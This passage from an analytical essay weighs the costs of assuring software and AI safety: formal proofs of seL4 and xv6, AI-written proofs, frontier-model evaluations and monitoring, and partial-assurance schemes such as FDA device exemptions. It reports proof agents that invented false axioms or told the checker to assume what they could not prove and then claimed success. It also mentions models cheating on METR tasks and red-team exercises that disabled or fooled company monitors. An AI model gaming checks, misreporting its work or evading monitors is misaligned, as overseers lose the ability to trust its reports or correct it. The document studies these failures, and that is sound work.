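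In February 2014 the FAA let manufacturers of these indicators declare that their products met an industry standard, instead of requiring full certification. In March 2016 it extended a similar approach to other optional equipment under a policy on "non-required safety enhancing equipment", or NORSEE. The equipment must supplement the required instruments, and its failure must not create a serious hazard. Indicators for factory-built planes have sold for around $1,500 before installation.

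It is hard to tell how many crashes this has prevented, because a mechanic can often install the equipment with just a logbook entry, which saves the owner money but leaves no central record of which planes have it. Pilots who buy optional safety equipment may also be more careful than others. But the reasoning behind the policy is sound, because a pilot whose optional indicator stops working still has the instruments the plane had before. A misleading reading is more dangerous, so the FAA still examines the equipment to some extent.

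### What it cost to prove a kernel correct

A formal proof starts from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do. Engineers write an argument that the code meets the specification for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Failure-free testing costs more as the tolerable failure rate falls, whereas the cost of a proof depends on the size of the program and how much must be proved about it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites evidence that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a specification twice as long needs a proof four times as long.

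The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues report that it took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and 20.5 person-years to prove correct. About nine of the person-years spent on proof went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The total cost was $362 a line, or roughly $3.1 million. They estimated that a similar kernel would cost $127 a line, or $1.1 million, using the same methods again.

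Verifying seL4 would be much cheaper per line than the $1,000 for a Common Criteria certificate. It would also give stronger evidence, since even the seventh Common Criteria level doesn't require a formal link between the code and the design. But the comparison comes from seL4's own developers, and their figure leaves out an evaluator's fees. Repeating the work would take eight person-years, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of that size with no assurance.

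The proof also found bugs that testing had missed. Student projects and an early conversion to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began in earnest. The proof found another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The main theorem is that the C code behaves exactly as specified. Later proofs extended this to the machine code and showed that the kernel can stop one program from altering or reading another's data. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not the start-up code or 600 lines of assembly code. It also assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The security proofs assume that devices such as disks can't write directly to memory, and they don't rule out timing leaks, in which one program learns a secret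 from how long another takes.

Changing the kernel after the proof was expensive, and the size of the change was a poor guide to the cost.

| Change to seL4 | Work to make it | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call combining existing ones | 1 day | Up to about a week |
| Interrupts and memory management | Several months | 1.5–2 years |
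| New way of replying to messages | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 year |

Klein and colleagues chose a design that took about ten times longer to respond to interrupts than seemed achievable, because the faster design would have been hard to prove correct.

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proof for the seL4 kernel ran to 200,000 lines. A compiler has an unusually clear specification, because its output must behave as its input specifies. Proof also makes economic sense for compilers and kernels because thousands of products can use the same one and share the cost. The developer of a specialist program with a few hundred users has to pay for the whole proof.

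### How AI changed the price

At the start of 2026, general AI models were still unreliable at writing verification proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) shows that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4, although each spent only about a minute on it. By autumn, researchers were using AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, to verify whole systems.

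*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a 6,657-line teaching kernel. The two researchers took 102 days and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of some rented computers. If both had worked full-time at the same cost per year as seL4's engineers, the total would be about $12 a line, a thirtieth of seL4's. Claude agents wrote more than a million lines of proof, which nobody had to read because the proof checker accepted them. The researchers still typed 6,058 instructions and designed the overall approach themselves.

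The xv6 proof covers some things that the seL4 proofs left out, including the start-up code, several processors running at once, and a disk that writes directly to memory. Unlike the seL4 proofs, it doesn't show that one program can't read another's secrets. It shows that any output the system produces is permitted, but not that the system ever produces any.

Repairing a proof has become cheaper too. Any edit to xv6 changes the machine code that the proof describes, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to update the proof 26 times. The typical update took an agent 35 minutes, and the longest took 12.2 hours. For a product that changes several times a year, the cost of repairs may matter more than the cost of the first proof.

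Other projects also report steep falls in cost:

- Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, verified an encryption library used by the messaging app Signal in 11.4 hours, for $467 in AI fees. The library's developers had reported five months of work by three people. The times aren't directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues supplied the main specifications, a library of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things.
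- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used agents to write and verify almost all of a 77,700-line collection of security software. He estimates that supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying it by hand. This rests on one comparison, in which six hours of supervision replaced about six weeks of a junior developer's work. For most of the collection, the agents proved only that the code was free of certain run-time errors, such as reading outside a block of memory.
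- In *SafeJIT* (2026), one researcher guided agents that wrote and verified an engine for running JavaScript programs in four weeks.
- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

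These are successes that researchers chose to write up. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer measure of how often agents succeed. Agents had 90 minutes to write and prove each of 43 software projects. The best agent completed 27, and ten were not completed by any agent. The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications, but a program with one unproved specification may still contain the bug that the proof would have ruled out. Newer models have appeared since. A system built specifically for proofs, described in *RAIN* (2026), proved more than 90% of the theorems in several benchmarks.

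Agents also report success on proofs they haven't completed. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported that it had completed 97.1% of the proofs for the encryption library. An audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the agent had invented, and ten of these were false. The instructions had forbidden new axioms, but no program enforced the rule until Sun and colleagues added automatic checks for this and other tricks. One of Philipp's agents reported success after telling the proof checker to assume what the agent couldn't prove. A buyer therefore has to check what a proof assumes as well as whether the checker accepted it.

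Suppose a proof could replace the $3 million test in the running example for about $80,000, the estimate above for xv6. Testing first would then be the best choice for society in all three cases, because the information would be worth far more than the proof costs. The developer in case C could also pay for the proof out of its expected earnings of $1.9 million. But this works only if the proof can establish that the product is safe.

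### Proving the wrong thing

In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, to keep pilots from engaging it in the air. The plane slid on rainwater without its wheels turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust on the ground. In Jackson's simplified account, the software met its requirement, but the requirement was wrong because it equated turning wheels with having landed. A formal proof that the software met the requirement would have succeeded. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

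AI-written proofs have the same weakness. Philipp's agent wrote a program for secure connections that combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when it made encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because no specification covered the order. The mistake showed up only when the program tried to exchange messages with OpenSSH, an independently written program for the same kind of connection.

Writing a specification for each of Anthropic's 123 libraries would have taken a lot of expert work, so the project reused existing test programs that feed random inputs to a library to see whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a proof that one of these test programs never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. Yet the library still reads memory it shouldn't if a user reads twice from the same file handle, which the test program never does. A buyer who sees the word "verified" could easily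 assume that the proof rules out this error.

Reviewers don't have to read a proof that a proof checker has verified, but they still have to read the statement of the theorem. To understand the main xv6 theorem, a reviewer needs about 4,600 lines of definitions and a description of the processor that is about 21,000 lines long. Late in the project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered that their theorem about surviving a power cut was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document but hadn't pointed it out.

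Someone also has to check the assumptions about hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 test cases on a software emulator, a real chip and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies with their mathematical model. For example, the model assumed that the disk carried out requests in order, but the emulated disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and repaired the proof. The work also uncovered an error in the official processor description. Tests like these can't rule out further mistakes in a model.

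So far, AI has helped less with this work than with the proofs. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) finds that agents struggle to translate an informal claim into the right theorem. They tend to weaken the claim or add an unjustified assumption if this makes the proof succeed. The paper recommends that human experts take responsibility for the specification and audit it. For a specialist product, those experts may be as scarce as the people who would otherwise grade its tests.

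### Why a neural network is harder

To prove that its rope tool never approves a dangerous rope, the firm in the first section would need a mathematical description of every photograph and maintenance record that should lead to rejection. If it had one, it could program the rule directly and wouldn't need a neural network. Even such a description might not be enough, because a rope with hidden corrosion can have the same photograph and records as a sound one.

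A general-purpose model's task is even less well defined. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. Nobody has written a complete specification of safe behaviour for such a model, so even a cheaper proof system would have no theorem to prove.

Engineers can prove that the software running a network does its arithmetic correctly and never crashes. But the network's behaviour comes from its learned weights, so software that multiplies them perfectly can still give terrible advice. Researchers can also prove narrow facts about some networks, such as that slightly changing a photograph's brightness won't change the answer. This rules out one kind of error, but the network could still give the same wrong answer for the original photograph and every slightly brighter version.

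### Verifying the software around the model

People who expect proof to help anyway often propose verifying the software that limits what a model can do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that engineers used seL4 on an autonomous helicopter to keep untrusted components from interfering with critical ones. The xv6 proof covers a sandbox, a restricted environment in which any program can run but can change only the files it has been given access to. If an AI agent ran in such a sandbox, its developer would know that it couldn't delete the rest of a user's files, without having to predict its behaviour. The agent might still leak information, because the proof doesn't cover that.

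*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the same idea to promises that AI agents make to each other. An agent can use any model to produce a proof that an action complies with the agent's commitments, and a checker lets the action through only if the proof is correct. This suits commitments that people can state exactly, such as a spending limit, but a promise to give good advice would be much harder to state that way.

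Rushby's work suggests that a verified monitor could greatly reduce the cost of testing. Suppose a complex program fails once in 1,000 uses, and a simple monitor is supposed to catch every dangerous failure. An assessor who has examined the monitor's proof, specification and assumptions believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has any flaw. Under Rushby's conditions, the assessor can multiply the two figures and put the chance of system failure at no more than 1 in a million per use. The developer would then need 3,000 failure-free runs of the complex program instead of three million of the whole system. At the earlier price of $475 a run, testing would cost about $1.4 million instead of $1.4 billion.

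The saving depends on whether the monitor can recognise danger. A monitor on the rope tool could reject any rope with too many broken wires or too small a diameter, if someone had measured both correctly. It couldn't detect corrosion that doesn't show up in those measurements, so an assessor could not put the chance that the monitor is flawed as low as 1 in 1,000. A monitor on a chatbot could reliably block access to a bank account, but not every piece of dangerous advice. Developers still have to test the model itself for those failures.

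## What evaluating frontier AI systems costs in 2026

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose AI model behaves safely, so developers and outside evaluators run it on tasks and see what it does. Besides the cost of running the model, there is the cost of designing the tasks and grading the answers. To compare the model with human experts, evaluators need experts to attempt the same tasks. They also repeat the runs to measure how much the results vary by chance, and read the logs to check that the model didn't cheat. Outside evaluators also need access to the model, which the developer can refuse.

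### What a benchmark costs to run

The EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation, published unusually detailed evaluation costs on Hugging Face in April 2026. One example is PaperBench, in which an AI agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. With OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the agent's work costs about $400 a paper, or $8,000 in all. A second model grades the results against 8,316 criteria, which adds $66 a paper, or $1,320. Renting processors brings the total for one evaluation of one agent to about $9,500, or $475 a paper, which is the cost per run used in earlier sections.

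The grading is cheap only because a small model does it. If o1 did the grading too, it would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, roughly twice as much as everything else combined. Many groups can't afford the full benchmark, so OpenAI also offers a version that grades the agent's code without running it. This cuts the cost by more than half, but the result no longer shows whether the code reproduces the paper's findings.

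The lower price used earlier, $1.84 a run, comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Costs varied widely. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that completed 40% of the tasks cost $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171. Part of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and controls how often it is called. An evaluation's price therefore means little unless the model, the scaffold and the spending limit are specified.

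These prices are for a single pass, which can be misleading. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, performance can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight attempts. If the agent had an independent 60% chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed all eight times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. So it does some tasks reliably and others inconsistently, and a single pass doesn't show which are which.

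| Evaluation | Work involved | One pass | Eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | Up to $2,829 | Up to $22,632 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 data-science competitions, 24 hours each | $5,500 | $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 papers | $9,500 | $76,000 |
| HAL | Nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 | $320,000 |

Repeating the runs shows how consistent an agent is but doesn't test it in new situations. Eight passes through HAL would produce nearly 174,000 runs but do little to support a claim of a lower failure rate in real use.

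Faulty tests also add to the cost. An agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench. On two of HAL's benchmarks, roughly 40% of runs had errors in the test environment. HAL's researchers discovered from their logs that one scaffold was leaking test data to the agent, and had to remove that scaffold. They have since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

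### Ranking models is easier than bounding a danger

Some static benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions, each with one answer to grade, can be made far cheaper. In a study cited by Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing needed for HELM, a large static benchmark, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because the differences between models tend to show up on a small share of the questions.

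Agent benchmarks can be shortened much less. The best method so far keeps only the tasks completed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, which lowers the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Each remaining task still takes a long run with many steps, and its outcome can vary between attempts. There is no general shortcut for tests in which the agent has to train models.

A method that preserves a ranking of models may discard evidence that a safety claim needs. Suppose MMLU's 14,000 questions were dangerous requests, drawn at random from those the model will receive, and the model refused every one. The failure-free rule would support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in about 4,700 requests. If the model were tested on only 100 of them and refused them all, the rule would support a claim of only fewer than 1 in 33, even if those 100 ranked the models well.

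The shortcut for agent benchmarks is worse for this purpose, because it discards the tasks that hardly any agent has completed. A developer trying to show that its new model can't do something dangerous needs those tasks. Cheap benchmarks can help the rope-tool firm choose which general model to build on, but they don't measure how often the finished tool will pass a bad rope.

### Why time horizons cost more as models improve

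*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, because it is hard to tell from a benchmark score what a model can do in practice. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, or about 1,000 runs in all, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a human time *t* is

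1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

To estimate *h*, METR needs some tasks that the agent fails. If an agent completes nearly everything, its horizon might be slightly longer than the longest task or many times longer. METR ran into this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

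The obvious remedy is longer tasks, but the cost of paying people to attempt them for comparison rises in proportion to their length. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays at least $50 an hour. Ten such tasks with three attempts each would cost at least $240,000. METR could afford this, but Lee doubts that it could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

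The problem also gets worse quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's original trend as a doubling every four months in the length of task that the best models can complete. If that continued, a suite that needed 160-hour tasks this year would need 1,280-hour tasks next year. One attempt would cost $64,000 and take a full-time programmer more than seven months, and there would be newer models to test by then.

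METR released a larger suite of tasks on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks would, by METR's estimate, take people far longer than those in the original suite. Estimating a task's length is much cheaper than paying somebody to finish it, but it makes the horizon less certain.

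*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling times of the time horizon by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimated human times may therefore be good enough for tracking progress, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a model is safely below a fixed limit.

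An evaluator that adds 200-hour tasks also needs to check whether the time a task takes humans still predicts how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

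METR has tried cheaper substitutes for timing people. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to a project to speed up the training of a small language model, and had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, a figure METR calls very uncertain. METR then had six AI models work on the same problem, with budgets of up to $10,000.

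Evaluators still have to pay skilled people to design tests instead of leaving the work to AI, and there aren't many such people. One task in METR's new suite required models to invent new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful.

### Small computing budgets understate what a model can do

An evaluator can save money by stopping each run early. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how this affects the results. Its researchers raised the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that an agent could use on each task and recorded how the agent's success rate changed.

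On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the time horizon of the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. This was the horizon for 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model could complete a simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

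A spending limit distorts the results most for the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows almost in proportion to the time a task takes a person, so a fixed limit that is enough for short tasks cuts off long ones. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, progress was about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

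A low testing budget makes a model look safer than it is, because the model would be better able to carry out an attack for a criminal who was willing to spend more. Token prices also keep falling, so an attack that is too expensive today may be cheap while the model is still in use. If the success rate is still rising when the evaluator runs out of money, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

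Larger token limits can make the test far more expensive. Hugging Face gives a price of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.1, an older model. At that price, running 80 tasks six times each would cost up to $18,000 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run and up to $360,000 with a limit of 50 million. The bill would be lower if the agent finished early or the supplier discounted repeated text, and higher if the agent wrote a lot, because output tokens cost five times as much.

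More spending doesn't always reveal more capability. In AISI's tests on health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In HAL's tests, longer reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it writes. It is trying to find the point at which a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Reliable forecasts would save a lot of money, but evaluators would still need some expensive runs to check them.

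### The price of investigating an incident

Finding out why a model misbehaved can cost more than an ordinary evaluation. In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, investigating a security incident involving OpenAI's agents. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, four weeks after the first visit.

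METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which OpenAI supplied free. That is more than the $320,000 cost of eight passes through HAL. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

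Salaries were probably a small part of the total. If all three investigators had worked full-time for the whole four weeks, at $150 an hour, their time would have been worth $72,000. Computing is usually the easy part of an evaluation to buy, but here the investigators needed OpenAI to raise its normal limits on how fast they could use its models so that they could spend the money quickly enough.

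This investigation covered only the agents' behaviour over a few days and left out OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. A full inquiry would also look for the causes in the model's training and check whether the proposed remedies dealt with them. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A study on that scale could easily cost millions of dollars.

### What limits the largest developers

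These are large sums for a charity or a university, but less so for the best-funded evaluators. In late 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in the following year (METR, 2025). By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That would pay for the credits in more than 170 investigations like the one at OpenAI, though METR also has to pay its staff. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that thieves used METR's stolen credentials for three weeks before anyone noticed, partly because METR normally used so many tokens itself.

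The largest developers take in tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in METR's $71 million in about 16 hours. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million, so the $3 million test in the running example would add only 3% to 6% to that cost. A large developer might still decide that a specialist product wasn't worth a $3 million test, but it could not plausibly say that the same test was unaffordable for its main model.

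Time is scarcer than money. METR's 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks because the test software breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to review suspicious runs. METR also skips some models because its capacity is limited. As of May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a developer wants to release a model within a week, the results may arrive too late to affect its decision, which would make even a cheap evaluation worthless.

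Reviewing the runs takes time because models sometimes cheat, and the result can depend on how evaluators score those attempts. In METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, counting the attempts flagged as cheating as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Paying for another thousand runs would reduce the statistical error in each figure but wouldn't settle which to use.

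Evaluators also need access that they cannot simply buy. For its first report on risks across the industry, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as non-public information from the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers also worked inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The companies had to consent to all of this. The section on shared testing discusses who pays evaluators and on what terms.

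A valid method may be the hardest thing to obtain. METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues that people are discussing how to verify safety claims before anyone knows how to measure the risks. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

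These are partly shortages of money, since a developer could hire more evaluators, pay for research into better methods and give outsiders more computing. A company that started doing this two years ago would be better equipped now. But new staff need training and new methods need testing, so money spent today mostly benefits later models. If the evidence for the current model can't be ready in time, the developer has to delay the model or release it with weaker evidence.

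### Who cannot afford to test

Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three passes each, costs more than $150,000. A single run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Hugging Face warns that academics, journalists and even government safety institutes now reach the limits of their budgets before they face technical limits. If only the developers can afford reliable results, outsiders can't check the developers' figures.

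A small firm also can't rely on general benchmarks, because they don't test its product. Suppose the rope-tool firm built a suitable test that cost as much to run as PaperBench. Eight passes would cost $76,000, so the firm would spend $152,000 in a year when its supplier replaced the underlying model twice. With 300 subscribers, it would have to charge each of them about $500 that year to cover the runs alone. It would also have to pay for the ropes and for inspectors to identify the bad ones.

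Testing can be most expensive relative to development for people who adapt open models, because they save most of the cost of building a model but still have to pay to test it. A laboratory that can afford to adapt a small open model may not be able to afford the benchmarks that other researchers take seriously. The original developer's test results are only partly useful, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

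In an extreme case from scientific computing in the EvalEval figures, training a model once, on a single processor for 12 hours, costs about $30, but evaluating its design costs about $2,400. The evaluation uses The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets, and requires training the model 80 times. Testing every saved version of a model multiplies the cost again. The developers of Pythia, a family of open language models, released 2,464 saved versions so that others could study how models change during training. Perlitz and colleagues noted that evaluating all the versions of a model can cost more than training it.

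### Monitoring as a running cost

Developers also pay to monitor their systems after testing. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system covers only the riskiest work and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. Monitoring therefore adds well under 20% to OpenAI's total computing bill. If the riskiest work made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, for example, monitoring would add 2%.

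Unlike the cost of a test, the cost of monitoring rises with use. In the terms of the first section, a test adds to the fixed cost *F*, whereas monitoring reduces *m*, the amount the developer keeps from each user. This makes monitoring easier to afford in a small market, where there is less activity to watch. But the cost continues for as long as the product is in use, and a popular product may cost far more to monitor than it did to test.

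Suppose the product in case C of the running example uses $5 million of computing over its lifetime, and monitoring adds 20%, or $1 million. The developer's profit falls from $2 million to $1 million, so it would still sell the product if the law required monitoring, but not if the law required the $3 million test. If monitoring prevented 80% of the $10 million expected harm, society could expect to gain $4 million, slightly more than the $3.65 million from testing first. If it prevented only 30%, society could expect to lose $1 million.

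So the developer needs evidence of how much harm the monitoring prevents, which requires another evaluation. Relying on monitoring also assumes that harm builds up slowly enough for somebody to step in, which would not be true of a single catastrophic failure. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees worked with one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At Anthropic, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although METR thinks the models of the time would have found this very hard, because monitors would have caught them planning it.

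## Partial assurance: claiming less and limiting use

A developer that can't afford the full test, or can't finish it in time, can still gather some evidence and claim only what that evidence supports. Medical regulators have accepted such partial assurance for decades when patients had few alternatives, and their records show how often developers later supply the missing evidence.

### Five ways to claim less

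The rope-tool firm wanted to claim, with 95% confidence, that its tool passes fewer than 1 in 10,000 bad ropes. That would take a test on 30,000 bad ropes, which it can't get. It could offer weaker assurance in any of five ways, or combine several.

| Form | What the firm could offer | What the buyer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | The same claim with 50% confidence, which takes about 7,000 bad ropes | The confidence level |
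| Narrower claim | The tool is fit to decide which ropes an inspector looks at first | That it is not fit to approve a rope |
| Limited users | Only trained inspectors may use it, and they still examine every rope | Who may not use it, and why |
| Provisional approval | A two-season licence, during which the firm completes the study | What evidence is missing, and when it is due |
| Precautionary safeguards | A separate magnetic test of every older rope, because the firm can't rule out that the tool misses hidden corrosion | Which danger the firm could not rule out |

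A firm could also test 300 ropes and sell the tool as "tested" without saying more. It would save just as much money, but buyers would not have the information in the right-hand column and would assume whatever they hoped was true. Inspectors will still examine every rope if they know the tool is fit only for sorting ropes, but they may not if they have heard only that it passed its tests.

### A cheaper, imperfect test

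The running example has so far used a perfect test that costs $3 million. An imperfect test might instead cost $0.5 million, catch 80% of unsafe products and never fail a safe one. Before testing, the product still has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Out of every 100 such products, 95 are safe and pass, four are unsafe and fail, and one is unsafe but passes. The product therefore has a 96% chance of going on sale, including a 1% chance of going on sale while unsafe.

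| Case | Benefit (96% of social value) | Expected harm (1% of *H*) | Cost of test | Net result | With the perfect test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.92m | $0.2m | $0.5m | +$1.22m | −$1.1m | Imperfect test |
| B | $1.92m | $2m | $0.5m | −$0.58m | −$1.1m | Withhold |
| C | $6.72m | $2m | $0.5m | +$4.22m | +$3.65m | Imperfect test |

In case A, the imperfect test also beats releasing the product untested, which gains $1 million. In case C, the perfect test would catch the one unsafe product in a hundred that the cheap test misses. Catching it is worth $1.93 million (1% of the $200 million harm, less the lost benefit), but the perfect test costs $2.5 million more.

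In Case B, by contrast, the test would be useless even if it were free, because its result can't change the decision. A product that passes still has a 1 in 96 chance of being unsafe, slightly more than the 1% at which releasing it breaks even. To be worth $0.5 million, the test would have to catch about 86% of unsafe products.

The figures also depend on the test having no false alarms. If it failed one safe product in ten, the gain in case C would fall to about $3.56 million, and the perfect test would be the better buy.

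With the cheap test, the developer in case C can expect to earn $1.92 million before paying $0.5 million for the test. That leaves a profit of $1.42 million, so it would go ahead without a subsidy, but as before, it won't test unless the law requires it. Society gains $4.22 million if the law requires only the cheap test, and nothing if the law requires the perfect one, because the developer then withholds the product. Somebody has to accept the remaining 1 in 96 chance, which the next section discusses.

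### Medical devices for a few thousand patients

In 1990 the US Congress created an exemption for medical devices that treat or diagnose rare conditions, because their makers struggled to gather enough clinical evidence for normal approval. The FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* explains that a device qualifies if the condition affects no more than 8,000 Americans a year.

The maker must show that the device's probable benefit outweighs its risk, given the other treatments available, and that the device won't expose patients to an unreasonable or significant risk, but it doesn't have to prove that the device works. According to the FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*, the maker must submit all the clinical experience it can reasonably obtain, favourable or not. The FDA charges no application fee and has 75 days to decide, compared with 180 for an ordinary application without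 an advisory panel.

In return, the maker accepts several limits. Only facilities with an ethics board to oversee the device may use it. The exemption is unavailable if a comparable device is already on the market through the normal route. The label must also carry the statement "The effectiveness of this device for this use has not been demonstrated."

Makers generally may not sell these devices at a profit. There are exceptions for devices meant for children, and for adult conditions that children don't get or get too rarely for a children's version to be practical. Even then, the number a maker can sell at a profit each year is limited to 8,000 times the number one patient needs in a year. If each patient needs two devices a year, the maker can sell 16,000 at a profit. It can sell any number beyond that, but only at cost.

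The profit rule stops a company from using the weaker standard as a cheap way into a large market, but it also weakens the case for developing the device at all. Although the exemption lowers the cost of the evidence, the profit rule lowers the reward, unlike the orphan-drug incentives described earlier, which raise it.

### Accelerated approval: evidence promised for later

Since 1992 the FDA has also given provisional approval to drugs for serious diseases. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, which the FDA thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit.

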